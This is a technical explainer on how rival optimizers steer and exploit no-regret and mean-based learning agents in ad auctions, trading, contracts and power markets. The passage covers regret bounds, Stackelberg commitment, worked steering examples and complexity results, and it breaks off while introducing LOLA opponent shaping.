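# How competing AI agents exploit each other's learning in auctions, trading and power grids

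## Learning agents in auctions, markets and power grids

A learning agent is software that changes how it acts based on the results of its earlier actions. Such programs bid for advertising space on web pages, trade shares and futures, and decide when a battery should draw power from the grid or sell it back. The parties they deal with often learn too. A rival that knows how an agent responds to results can manipulate it by influencing the results it gets. Even without manipulation, agents that adapt to one another can end up with high prices or unstable behaviour that nobody designed.

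In a simple example, a program bids in 1,000 consecutive auctions, each for an item worth 0.50 to the program's owner. It can bid 0, which wins nothing and costs nothing, or bid 1, which wins the item at a price it learns only afterwards. It keeps a running total of what each bid has earned and picks the bid with the higher total. The seller knows this and gives the item away to a bid of 1 for the first 500 rounds, so the program's total for that bid climbs to 250. The seller then charges 1 for each remaining round. The program now loses 0.50 a round, but it keeps buying because its total for bidding 1 stays above zero until the end. It finishes having paid 500 for items worth 500, whereas it would have kept a gain of 250 if it had stopped buying when the price rose.

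Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) use this example, for any number of rounds, in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*. They partly defend the program on the grounds that a bidder who has not seen the price schedule cannot tell during the auction whether the high prices will last, and so cannot know when to quit.

### Best responses, equilibrium and commitment

Game theory deals with situations in which each party's payoff depends on what the others do. Suppose a seller of advertising space charges a high or a low price, and an advertiser runs a small or a large campaign. Each cell gives the seller's payoff first and the advertiser's second.

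| | Small campaign | Large campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **High price** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Low price** | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the other player does. The advertiser's best response to a low price is a large campaign, which pays it 3 rather than 2. Its best response to a high price is a small campaign, which pays it 1 rather than 0. The seller earns more from the high price whatever the advertiser does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. This game has exactly one, in which the seller sets the high price, the advertiser runs a small campaign, and each earns 1. Both would prefer the low price with the large campaign, but the advertiser knows that a seller who expected a large campaign would raise the price.

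If the seller first commits to the low price, in a way the advertiser can see and trust, the advertiser runs the large campaign and the seller gets 2. The seller can earn more by committing to a random price. If the seller charges the high price half the time, both campaigns earn the advertiser 1.5 on average, so charging the low price slightly more often makes the large campaign the better choice. The seller's average can then get arbitrarily close to 2.5. This is the seller's Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first and letting the other best-respond. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets with a leader and followers.

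In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and repetition can replace commitment. A seller who keeps drawing prices from the slightly tilted lottery does not need to announce anything, because an advertiser that learns from results will gradually shift to the large campaign. The learner follows a fixed update rule, and the optimizer anticipates that rule and plans around it. The seller in the 1,000 auctions was also an optimizer, but it gained by changing its price partway through.

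### Regret and two update rules

The usual yardstick for a learner is regret: how much more the best single fixed action would have earned, in hindsight, than the agent did. Write $a_t$ for the agent's action in round $t$ and $u_t(a)$ for what action $a$ would have paid in that round. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t).$$

A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret per round, $R_T/T$, goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever payoffs the environment produces. This is a weaker guarantee than the name suggests. The program in the 1,000 auctions has a regret of exactly zero: bidding 1 throughout earns nothing overall, bidding 0 throughout earns nothing, and the program earned nothing. The formula compares the agent with fixed actions only, and it takes the rival's moves as given, even when the rival chose them because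 of how the agent learns. (Swap regret, a more demanding measure, also counts what the agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.)

Multiplicative weights is the textbook no-regret algorithm. The agent holds a weight for each action, picks actions with probability proportional to their weights, and after each round updates every weight by

$$w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\, e^{\eta\, u_t(a)},$$

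where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly one result counts. Let the advertiser in the table start with both weights at 1 and $\eta = 0.1$, and let the seller charge the low price. The small campaign would have paid 2, so its weight becomes $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The large one would have paid 3, so its weight becomes $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$. The probability of a large campaign rises from 50% to about 52.5%.

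Repeated multiplication adds up the exponents, so an action's weight depends only on its total payoff so far. After 100 rounds of low prices, the large campaign leads by 100. Each high-price round then cuts that lead by 1, and after 50 of them the advertiser still picks the large campaign more than 99% of the time. Braverman and colleagues call rules of this type mean-based, because they almost never pick an action whose total payoff is clearly below that of the best action.

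The update requires the payoff that each action would have produced. In display advertising, a bidder usually learns only the result of its own bid. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) models this as bandit feedback, a term that refers to a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he plays. Variants of the update such as EXP3 estimate the missing payoffs. Bidders on search platforms get more information, because the platforms' tools periodically report how many clicks other bids would have won and at what cost (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020, *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*).

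Q-learning suits problems in which an action changes the situation the agent faces next. A battery that sells at five o'clock has nothing to sell at seven. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. When it acts, earns $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right].$$

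Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future earnings. Suppose the estimate for selling from a full battery is 50, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent sells the stored energy for 40, which leaves the battery in a state whose best action has an estimated value of 20. The observed value is $40 + 0.9 \times 20 = 58$, so the estimate moves to $50 + 0.1 \times (58 - 50) = 50.8$. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random.

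In its simple tabular form, Q-learning converges on the right values if it keeps trying every action, its step size shrinks suitably, and the environment's rules stay fixed. Other learners break the last condition because they change their behavior. Selling at five o'clock earns a battery agent 40 until the other batteries learn to sell then too and push the price down. The agent then moves to six o'clock, and the others respond to that. Each learner therefore makes the environment non-stationary for the rest, meaning that the same action in the same situation has different consequences at different times, and an agent's stored experience reflects how its rivals used to behave.

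No-regret guarantees still hold, since they apply to any sequence of payoffs. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* restates the result that if every agent follows a no-regret algorithm, the time average of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play from which no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action. But bids can keep cycling while their average settles, and the average need not be a Nash equilibrium.

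### How deployed agents adapt

Real systems differ in when they learn, and so in how quickly a rival's behaviour can affect them. Some update their numbers while they operate. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) lists two popular designs in advertising. One uses the kind of controller found in cruise control to raise or lower bids and keep spending near a target rate. The other puts an internal price on the budget, raises that price when the campaign spends too fast, and lowers its bids accordingly. Neither resembles artificial intelligence in the popular sense, but both respond to results by a fixed formula, which is enough for an optimizer to exploit them.

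Other agents run a frozen model, which engineers retrain from time to time on fresh logs. Between retrainings the model maps inputs to actions in the same way, so a rival can influence it through its current inputs or, more slowly, through the logs that will train its successor. Reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, is often used this way. *Generative Large-Scale Pre-trained Models for Automated Ad Bidding Optimization* (2025) reports that it has succeeded in ad bidding but needs a lot of data, trains unstably and adapts poorly when auctions change. Many designs put a slower layer on top of a faster one. *An Adaptable Budget Planner for Enhancing Budget-Constrained Auto-Bidding in Online Advertising* (Duan, Huo and colleagues, 2025) divides a campaign into stages. A planner sets the budget for each stage and an ordinary bidder places the bids. The planner can adjust to a new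 advertiser from a few examples. The paper reports gains in simulation and in live trials.

A language model can adapt without any change to its weights, because its behaviour shifts as the history in its prompt grows. This is called in-context adaptation. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* described a contest called Alpha Arena. In each of four rounds with different conditions, the startup Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 each to trade US technology stocks for two weeks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the round that gave it information on its rivals' performance, though one two-week run cannot establish that the information helped. That round put a language model in the position of the advertiser in the table, with the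 added difficulty that nobody can write down the model's update rule.

### What learns, how fast, and who can watch

In an ad auction, it is mainly the bidder that learns. When someone opens a page, an exchange sends out a bid request describing the user and the context, as *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025) explains, and competing programs estimate the value of the slot and reply in real time. The advertiser sets only a budget and perhaps a required return on spending. A common design, according to *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026), multiplies all of the advertiser's values by a single number between 0 and 1. That number can change during a campaign, but far more slowly than the individual bids. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls autobidding the prevalent way to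 manage campaigns, and Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, points to growing use of bidding agents that borrow techniques from no-regret learning.

Bidders in these auctions typically do not even know who their competitors are, as *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) observes, while the auctioneer sees every bid. Sometimes the auctioneer also acts for buyers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how Meta and Google have been taking over the roles of both the seller's and the buyer's intermediaries. Search engines rarely publish how they set the reserve price, the lowest bid at which they will sell. Braverman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the reserve price changes over time even for a keyword with a single bidder.

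High-frequency traders send and cancel orders within microseconds, but their models mostly learn more slowly. The best recent count is in *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator. The Netherlands has an unusually large cluster of proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money). The AFM surveyed 323 firms in the first half of 2025, including 36 proprietary traders, of which 26 used AI or planned to within a year. About six in ten of these AI adopters used it to predict prices, and similar shares used it to tune trading algorithms' parameters and to improve strategies. Among all respondents that used machine learning, 80% used supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples, and 29% used reinforcement learning. Some 78% of all firms had no plans for autonomous AI agents in the next twelve months. So the typical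 learning system here predicts prices. In 2023 the AFM found that such models use features of the order book, the exchange's list of outstanding buy and sell orders, rather than a company's fundamentals.

Traders can see the order book, usually without names attached, and any of them can add orders to it. Trading models are trade secrets, so a firm cannot inspect a rival's model, but it can supply part of that model's input by placing orders. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets*, also from April 2026, says that regulators need a clearer view of how trading systems interact.

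Automatic controls correct a power grid's frequency within seconds, many wholesale markets set new prices every five minutes, and day-ahead auctions clear once a day. Machine learning is best established in forecasting demand, wind and sunshine, and has spread from there to software that bids on behalf of batteries and generators. Reinforcement learning for controlling voltage or power flows exists mainly in simulation, because an exploratory mistake on a live network can black out a city. Human operators and conventional optimisation programs with built-in physical limits still make most of those decisions. The market operator sees every offer, while participants see prices and, in some markets, their rivals' offers after a delay. Every connected device can also measure the grid's frequency, which reflects the combined effect of all the others. Companies that sell battery-bidding software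 advertise their earnings but keep their algorithms secret, so the extent of learning is harder to judge in power grids than in advertising or trading.

### Evidence from bidders on Bing

Theorems about no-regret learners matter in practice only if real bidders behave like them. On this question, later work most often cites Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), *Econometrics for Learning Agents*. They examined one week of search-ad auction data from Microsoft's Bing for nine advertiser accounts in a single industry. All nine accounts changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, so the advertisers probably used software. An account holds many listings, each of which pairs an ad with a keyword and has its own bid.

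Regret depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser, which outsiders cannot observe. For each possible value of a click, Nekipelov and colleagues therefore calculated what every alternative fixed bid would have earned that week, given the competition, and looked for the value that minimized the advertiser's regret. They express this regret as a fraction $\delta$, meaning that the advertiser earned at least $(1-\delta)$ times what the best fixed bid would have earned.

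For about 30% of the listings in an account, $\delta$ was practically zero. For the other 70%, it was spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.4, so a typical listing in this group earned about a fifth less than the best fixed bid would have, even under the valuation most favourable to it. Average bids were about 60% of the inferred values. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the larger errors as learning still in progress. These errors could equally come from a bidder that learns badly, or from a change in the value of a click during the week, which the method rules out by assumption.

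Later papers overstate the finding, which comes from nine hand-picked accounts, most of whose listings show sizeable regret. Braverman and colleagues describe behaviour on Bing as "largely consistent with no-regret learning", and Zhao repeats the phrase in 2026.

Noti and Syrgkanis set a harder test, asking whether a learning model could predict bidders' next bids. They used a larger Bing dataset covering 13 popular keywords over two weeks, with several thousand bidders (the exact number is proprietary). Their main model moves each bid a small step in the direction that would have raised the bidder's payoff in the last period. It predicted bids better than the traditional assumption that bidders best-respond at every step. It roughly matched standard machine-learning forecasts when conditions held steady, and clearly beat them when the market changed between the training and test periods.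 This is better evidence, though it covers only active bidders who had won the top position at least once, and a model can predict bids well even if bidders used a different rule. A platform that bids on an advertiser's behalf already knows the rule because it wrote it, so it doesn't need to infer the rule from bids.

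## How a rival steers a learner whose update rule it knows

The seller in the 1,000 auctions used its knowledge of the bidder's update rule to plan its prices. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player gains from the same knowledge in any repeated game between two players who each have a fixed list of actions.

### Running totals as a state

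Their analysis centres on mean-based learners. Let $\sigma_i(t)$ be the total that action $i$ would have earned up to round $t$ of a game with $T$ rounds. A learning rule is $\gamma$-mean-based if, for every pair of actions $i$ and $j$,

$$\sigma_i(t) < \sigma_j(t) - \gamma T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the learner plays } i \text{ in round } t] \le \gamma .$$

It is mean-based if this holds with a $\gamma$ that goes to zero as $T$ grows. For example, if multiplicative weights runs for 10,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01, an action that trails the leader by 500 has a relative weight of $e^{-5}$. The learner therefore picks it less than 1% of the time, well below the 5% limit for $\gamma = 0.05$. Common versions of EXP3 are also mean-based, as is Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds random noise to each action's total and picks the action with the highest result.

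The order of past events hardly matters with such a learner. Anyone who knows the running totals can predict its next move, except when two totals are close. Each action of the optimizer adds a known amount to each total, so the optimizer can steer the learner by choosing actions that shift the totals. It does not need the learner's exact formula, because a plan based on the totals works against every mean-based rule.

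### A game in which steering pays

Deng and colleagues prove that steering can beat commitment with the following game. The optimizer chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But a learner that expects Bottom prefers Mid, which gives the learner 1 and the optimizer −2.

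To find the Stackelberg value, suppose the optimizer commits to Bottom with probability $q$. The learner then gets $2q - 1$ on average from Mid and 0 from Right. If $q$ is above one half, Mid is the best response and the optimizer gets −2. If $q$ is one half or less, the optimizer gets 0 from Left, −2 from Mid and $4q - 2$ from Right, none of which is above 0. At exactly one half, Right ties with Mid as the best response and gives the optimizer 0. So the Stackelberg value is 0.

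The optimizer now plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Optimizer's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | about 900 |

During the first half, the learner plays Left, the optimizer earns nothing, and Mid's total falls to −500. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left's total now drops by 1 a round, and after 50 rounds it is no longer the highest. Mid is the best response to Bottom, but its total starts so far behind that it takes all 500 rounds of the second half to catch up. In the meantime Right has the highest total, so the learner plays Right and the optimizer earns 2 a round for about 450 rounds.

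That is 0.9 per round, in a game where commitment earns 0. The average approaches 1 as the learner's payoff of 0.1 shrinks, because the learner then switches away from Left sooner. This payoff cannot be zero, though, because the optimizer loses 2 when it plays Top against Right, so Left's total payoff has to exceed Right's early on. Deng and colleagues set the payoff to $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Left's lead then reaches the required $\gamma T$ after $\sqrt{\gamma}\,T$ rounds, which is a vanishing share of a long game.

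Like the bidder in the 1,000 auctions, the learner ends with a total of 0 and no regret. Its swap regret is 450, because it played Right in 450 rounds and would have earned 1 more in each by playing Mid.

### Steering as a control problem

The optimizer's plan can be described as a path through the learner's states. Only differences between totals affect the learner, so the state of a learner with three actions is a pair of numbers, Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. With both leads divided by the total number of rounds, the path starts at $(0, 0)$, reaches $(0.05, -0.5)$ halfway through the game and ends at $(-0.45, 0)$. It crosses from the region where Left leads into the region where Right leads, and stops at the edge of the region where Mid leads.

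Deng and colleagues show that the best plan fixed in advance is always the best such path, up to errors that vanish in long games. They also narrow the search for this path by showing that several moves within one region can be merged into a single mixture of moves with the same reward, so a plan needs to change only at the borders. Stretching every phase by the same factor leaves the average reward unchanged, because only the ranking of the totals matters. In 2019 they did not know how to compute the best path, but they conjectured that it either has at most as many steps as the learner has actions or settles into a repeating loop of at most that many steps.

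### When commitment is the limit

Against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value. It adjusts its Stackelberg strategy slightly, as the seller of advertising space does with its tilted lottery, so that the response it wants is better for the learner than any other by a clear margin. A learner that chose a different response in a fixed share of the rounds would build up regret in proportion to $T$, which a no-regret learner cannot do. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by a mixture of its other actions.

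Deng and colleagues also found three conditions under which the optimizer can get no more than this, apart from an extra amount whose average per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on.

A no-regret learner earns at least as much as the best fixed response to the optimizer's average play would. If the two payoffs always add up to the same number, the optimizer gets only what is left, which is at most its Stackelberg value per round.

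The same limit holds for any payoffs if the learner has no swap regret. In the rounds where such a learner played Right, Right must be nearly the best response to the optimizer's average play. Those rounds therefore resemble a commitment followed by a best response, and the optimizer gains no more from them than it would from such a commitment. In the three-action game, a learner with no swap regret would soon have answered Bottom with Mid.

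Finally, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to protect a learner with only two actions. Such a learner can replace its choices in three ways: always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange the two. No-regret learning keeps the gains from the first two replacements small, and the gain from exchanging the actions is the sum of those gains, so swap regret is small too. This applies to the bidder in the 1,000 auctions, which could bid only 0 or 1. The seller collected 500 from it, and would have collected almost as much with a fixed price just under 0.50. When the item's value varies from round to round, sellers can do better than a fixed price, and sometimes take nearly all of that value.

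Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that, for any game, a linear program gives the most an optimizer can earn per round against any no-regret learner. Some no-regret algorithm lets the optimizer reach this maximum, but they had to construct that algorithm for the purpose. In some games, no optimizer can reach the maximum against a mean-based learner.

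The protection from low swap regret also has gaps. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the optimizer's advantage can fade very slowly, and that games with private information or several successive moves require stronger conditions. Budgets cause another problem. Without a budget, a learner can avoid manipulation and keep its regret low by best-responding to calibrated forecasts, whose stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that with a budget, the calibration that prevents manipulation no longer ensures low regret. Advertisers nearly always have budgets, so they can rely less on the original theorem.

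### What remains in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, so the optimizer cannot beat the game's value by a fixed amount per round. It can still collect something over the whole game. Let $V$ be the value, the average that the optimizer can guarantee itself against any opponent. If the learner uses a constant step size $\eta$ (the learning rate in multiplicative weights), an optimizer that plays well earns a total between

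$$TV \quad\text{and}\quad TV + \frac{A}{\eta} + B\eta T,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. The extra terms are the standard bound on the learner's regret.

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, April 2026) shows how an optimizer can collect gains of both sizes. The learners it studies use Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a family of algorithms. Each learner chooses the mixture of actions that maximizes total payoff so far minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights.

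Their later paper uses the example of a penalty kick. The kicker gets 1 for a goal and −1 for a save, and the goalkeeper saves every shot to the side he dives to. The value of this game is 0. Suppose the goalkeeper uses multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.01$ over 10,000 kicks.

The first gain comes from the learner's slow start. If the goalkeeper can also stay in the centre, where he never saves a shot, the kicker gains by aiming left or right at random. The goalkeeper starts by staying in the centre a third of the time and takes a few hundred kicks to stop. By then the kicker has gained about 40 points. This total is about $0.4/\eta$, so a learner with half the step size loses twice as much. In general, the gain is proportional to $1/\eta$ and to the number of the learner's inferior actions.

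The second gain comes from predicting how the learner shifts after each round. Without the centre option, both dives are equally good against a random kicker, and a slow start loses no points. The kicker alternates left and right. After each left kick, the goalkeeper becomes slightly more likely to dive left (50.5%), so the kicker shoots right next. That right kick earns the kicker 0.01 points on average and returns the goalkeeper's totals to where they started. Over 5,000 pairs of kicks, the kicker gains 50 points, or $\eta T/2$.

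The goalkeeper cannot shrink both gains at once, because a smaller step prolongs the slow start and a larger one makes his movements easier to exploit. The best compromise is a step near $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes both gains grow like $\sqrt{T}$. In this example that comes to half a point per hundred kicks, and the rate falls as the game gets longer. The loss is minor for a learner that runs long, but one that engineers restart every morning repeats the losses of its slow start every day.

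Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also prove that alternating play works in most games with random payoffs. For two players with ten actions each, their bound covers about 99% of such games. For a learner with a quadratic penalty, the guaranteed gain is $\eta T$ multiplied by about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, so the theorem establishes how the gain grows but gives almost no information about its size. They assume that the optimizer knows the learner's update rule and step size exactly, and for their main results they also assume that the learner sees what every action would have earned.

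### Whether noise protects the learner

Real learners work with estimates, and many reduce their step size over time. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) adds both features. Its learner acts on totals disturbed by random noise, and the step size in round $t$ is proportional to $t^{-\rho}$, where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The optimizer never sees the noise and fixes its plan in advance.

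When the learner's step size shrinks over time, the rival's gain from a slow start mostly disappears, because a learner whose steps are large at first drops its bad actions quickly. For multiplicative weights, the gain stays below a fixed amount however long the game lasts. The same limit holds without any noise, so it comes from the shrinking step.

They also find that the optimizer can gain from where the learner settles. Suppose the goalkeeper saves every left shot he guesses but only half of the right ones. The kicker's safest mix is to shoot left a third of the time, which scores on two thirds of all kicks whichever way the goalkeeper dives. Because both dives do equally well, a goalkeeper with multiplicative weights keeps diving each way half the time, which is a poor defence because a right shot then scores 75% of the time. If the kicker always shot right, the goalkeeper would soon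 learn to dive right. So the kicker shifts only slightly towards the right and limits the total shift so that the goalkeeper barely reacts. This works whenever some strategy can beat the learner's average resting point, but the optimizer must be able to estimate that point.

The gains grow with the length of the game as follows.

| Source of the gain | Constant step, no noise | Shrinking step, with noise |
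|---|---|---|
| Slow start | $1/\eta$ | bounded for multiplicative weights |
| Resting point | $1/\eta$, if some strategy beats it | $T^{\rho}$, if some strategy beats it |
| Movement | $\eta T$ | $T^{1-\rho}$, with exceptions |

The exceptions depend on whether errors accumulate. If each round's error is replaced by a fresh one in the next, the shrinking step makes it harmless and alternating play still earns $T^{1-\rho}$. If the errors add up from round to round, the noise in the totals grows like $\sqrt{t}$. When $\rho$ is above one half, the step shrinks faster than this noise grows. When $\rho$ is below one half, the noise grows faster than the step shrinks, so the learner drifts towards whichever action the accumulated errors favour and hardly responds to a single kick. In the symmetric penalty game, this cuts the gain from $T^{1-\rho}$ to $\sqrt{T}$, and no plan fixed in advance can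 do better. For $\rho = 1/4$ and 10,000 kicks, the gain falls from the order of 1,000 to the order of 100.

Noise therefore weakens one kind of steering in one range of step sizes. At the standard choice of $\rho = 1/2$, the optimizer can still gain on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ if the noise averages to zero with finite variance and the learner's resting point is beatable. If the resting point is not beatable, the optimizer can gain as much through alternating play, though when errors accumulate, the proof requires a further condition on how similar the noise is in neighbouring rounds. Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition.

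### What the optimizer must know and compute

All of these plans require the optimizer to know the game, including the learner's payoffs, and most also require it to know the learner's update rule. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that receives advice about the learner's algorithm and uses it to approximate its Stackelberg strategy. The optimizer also needs to know when to change actions. In the three-action game, an optimizer that plays Bottom for 450 rounds too long loses everything it gained, because the learner has switched to Mid and the optimizer loses 2 a round. An optimizer that watches the learner's moves would notice the switch and stop.

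A rival that knows a learner's update rule may still be unable to compute the best plan against it. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves this for learners that use multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a plan whose total payoff over $T$ rounds is within $cT$ of the best, where $c$ is a positive constant. In some games, the average loss per round therefore doesn't shrink to zero, however long the game lasts. The proof builds games in which finding a good plan amounts to finding a short tour in a travelling salesman problem, where the traveller must visit every city once and each leg has length 1 or 2.

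In October, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*. They also found that letting the optimizer randomize in every round does not help. The difficulty disappears in zero-sum games, because the optimizer only has to best-respond to the learner's current mixed strategy in each round. Its total payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret.

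These worst-case results give a bidder or trader little protection. The hard games are artificial, and their number of actions grows with the number of rounds. An attacker also does not need the best plan if a good one is profitable. The plan for the three-action game has two steps, and anyone can check it by hand. The 2025 proof relies on a travelling salesman result about tours within about 0.2% of the shortest, so it does not show that a plan capturing most of the gain is hard to find. Assos and colleagues also list cases with efficient algorithms, including games with two actions per player, learners with a short memory, and several kinds of auctions and contracts.

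Not knowing the learner's payoffs is a more serious obstacle. An optimizer can try different strategies and watch how the learner responds, but a mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so each new strategy has to run long enough to outweigh what came before. If every test must last as long as all the earlier ones combined, twenty tests take about a million rounds. Brown and colleagues give a game with $M$ actions in which finding the Stackelberg strategy takes a number of rounds exponential in $M$ against a mean-based learner, but only polynomial in $M$ against any learner without swap regret. The slow adjustment that makes mean-based learners easy to exploit therefore also makes their payoffs hard to discover. Brown and colleagues also show that for online gradient descent, a common learning rule that forgets old results faster, the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the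 number of tests.

With more than one learner, the optimizer may not be guaranteed even its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) considers two learners who each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two conventions. The optimizer has only one action, and earns 1 under one convention and 0 under the other. Its Stackelberg value is 1, on the usual assumption that ties go its way. But if the learners start with the other convention, they have no regret and no reason to switch, so the optimizer gets 0 forever. In a second example, D'Andrea calculates the Stackelberg value from the optimizer's worst equilibrium instead of its best, which lowers the value to 0. The learners then cycle through three outcomes without regret, and the optimizer averages −1/3.

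The optimizer can still secure a lower benchmark, the payoff it gets if it commits first and the learners then settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it. (A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which nobody gains by replacing one action with another.) D'Andrea proves this for learners without swap regret. His examples concern what an optimizer can guarantee, and they do not show that facing an optimizer together protects learners from exploitation. Assos and colleagues cite work in which a seller exploits several no-regret buyers at once.

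### Contracts that pay both sides

Steering does not always hurt the learner. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who pays an agent a share of the revenue from the agent's work. Suppose a company hires a contractor who can choose among different levels of effort.

| Effort | Revenue per round | Cost to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
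| Low | 3 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 1.3 |
| High | 12 | 6.9 |

The contractor needs a share of at least 10% to choose low effort, 50% to choose medium effort and 80% to choose high effort. At those shares, the company would keep 2.7, 2.5 and 2.4 per round respectively. Its best fixed contract therefore pays 10%, which just covers the contractor's costs.

If the contractor is a mean-based learner, the company can do better with what Guruganesh and colleagues call a free-fall contract. The company pays slightly over 80% for 500 rounds and then pays nothing. When payment stops, the contractor's running totals are about 1,350 for high effort, 1,350 for medium and 1,050 for low. Each total then falls by the cost of that effort each round. Medium effort immediately has the highest total, and it stays highest for 300 rounds, until low effort catches up. During those rounds the company receives 5 a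 round without paying the contractor.

Over the 800 rounds, the company makes about 2,700, compared with 2,160 from the best fixed contract. The contractor earns 1,350 and then loses 390, so he finishes with 960, compared with 0 under the fixed contract. Both are better off because the company first had to pay generously for high effort, which produces far more revenue.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this can happen, using a family of games in which the agent has $n$ actions. Under the company's best free-fall contract, the agent earns at least $\frac{1}{2}\log n$. An agent with low swap regret would earn less, because it would force the company back to the best fixed contract. The contractor in the example would like to quit when the pay stops and keep all 1,350, but a company that expected this would not have offered him 80%.

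Whether the contractor gains depends on his average share over the whole period. Over the 800 rounds his share averages 50%, compared with 10% under the best fixed contract, and he earns 960, the same as medium or low effort would have earned him at a constant 50%. If the company kept paying nothing for another 3,200 rounds, his average share would drop to 10% and his total to zero. Only the company would then gain, averaging about 3.1 a round. With these numbers it has a reason to stop earlier, because it averages about 3.4 over the first 800 rounds. A company planning for 4,000 rounds would do best to lengthen both phases in proportion.

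The company can make that calculation only if it knows how long the relationship will last. It pays first and recovers its money later, so if the contractor leaves after round 500, the company has kept only 2.4 a round and would have done better with the fixed contract. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that Guruganesh and colleagues found that uncertainty about the end date can reduce the principal's advantage.

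## How agents learn to shape each other's learning

The optimizers in the last section already knew the update rule they planned against. An agent can also be trained to steer other agents. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent learns as well as for their immediate payoff. An "opponent" is any other player, including one the agent would benefit from cooperating with. Experiments usually pair a shaper with a naive learner, which adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff and treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment.

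### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Suppose agent 1 is the shaper and agent 2 is a naive learner. The behaviour of each depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, and their expected payoffs are $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. The learner repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest:

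$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

LOLA raises the payoff that agent 1 will get after this step. For a small step, that payoff is

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big) \;\approx\; V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1 .$$

The inner gradient is with respect to $\theta_2$, because the learner can change only its own parameters. Its value still depends on $\theta_1$, since agent 1's behaviour affects what pays for the learner. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses, LOLA treats the learner's step as a function of $\theta_1$ and differentiates through it. Agent 1 then moves in the direction

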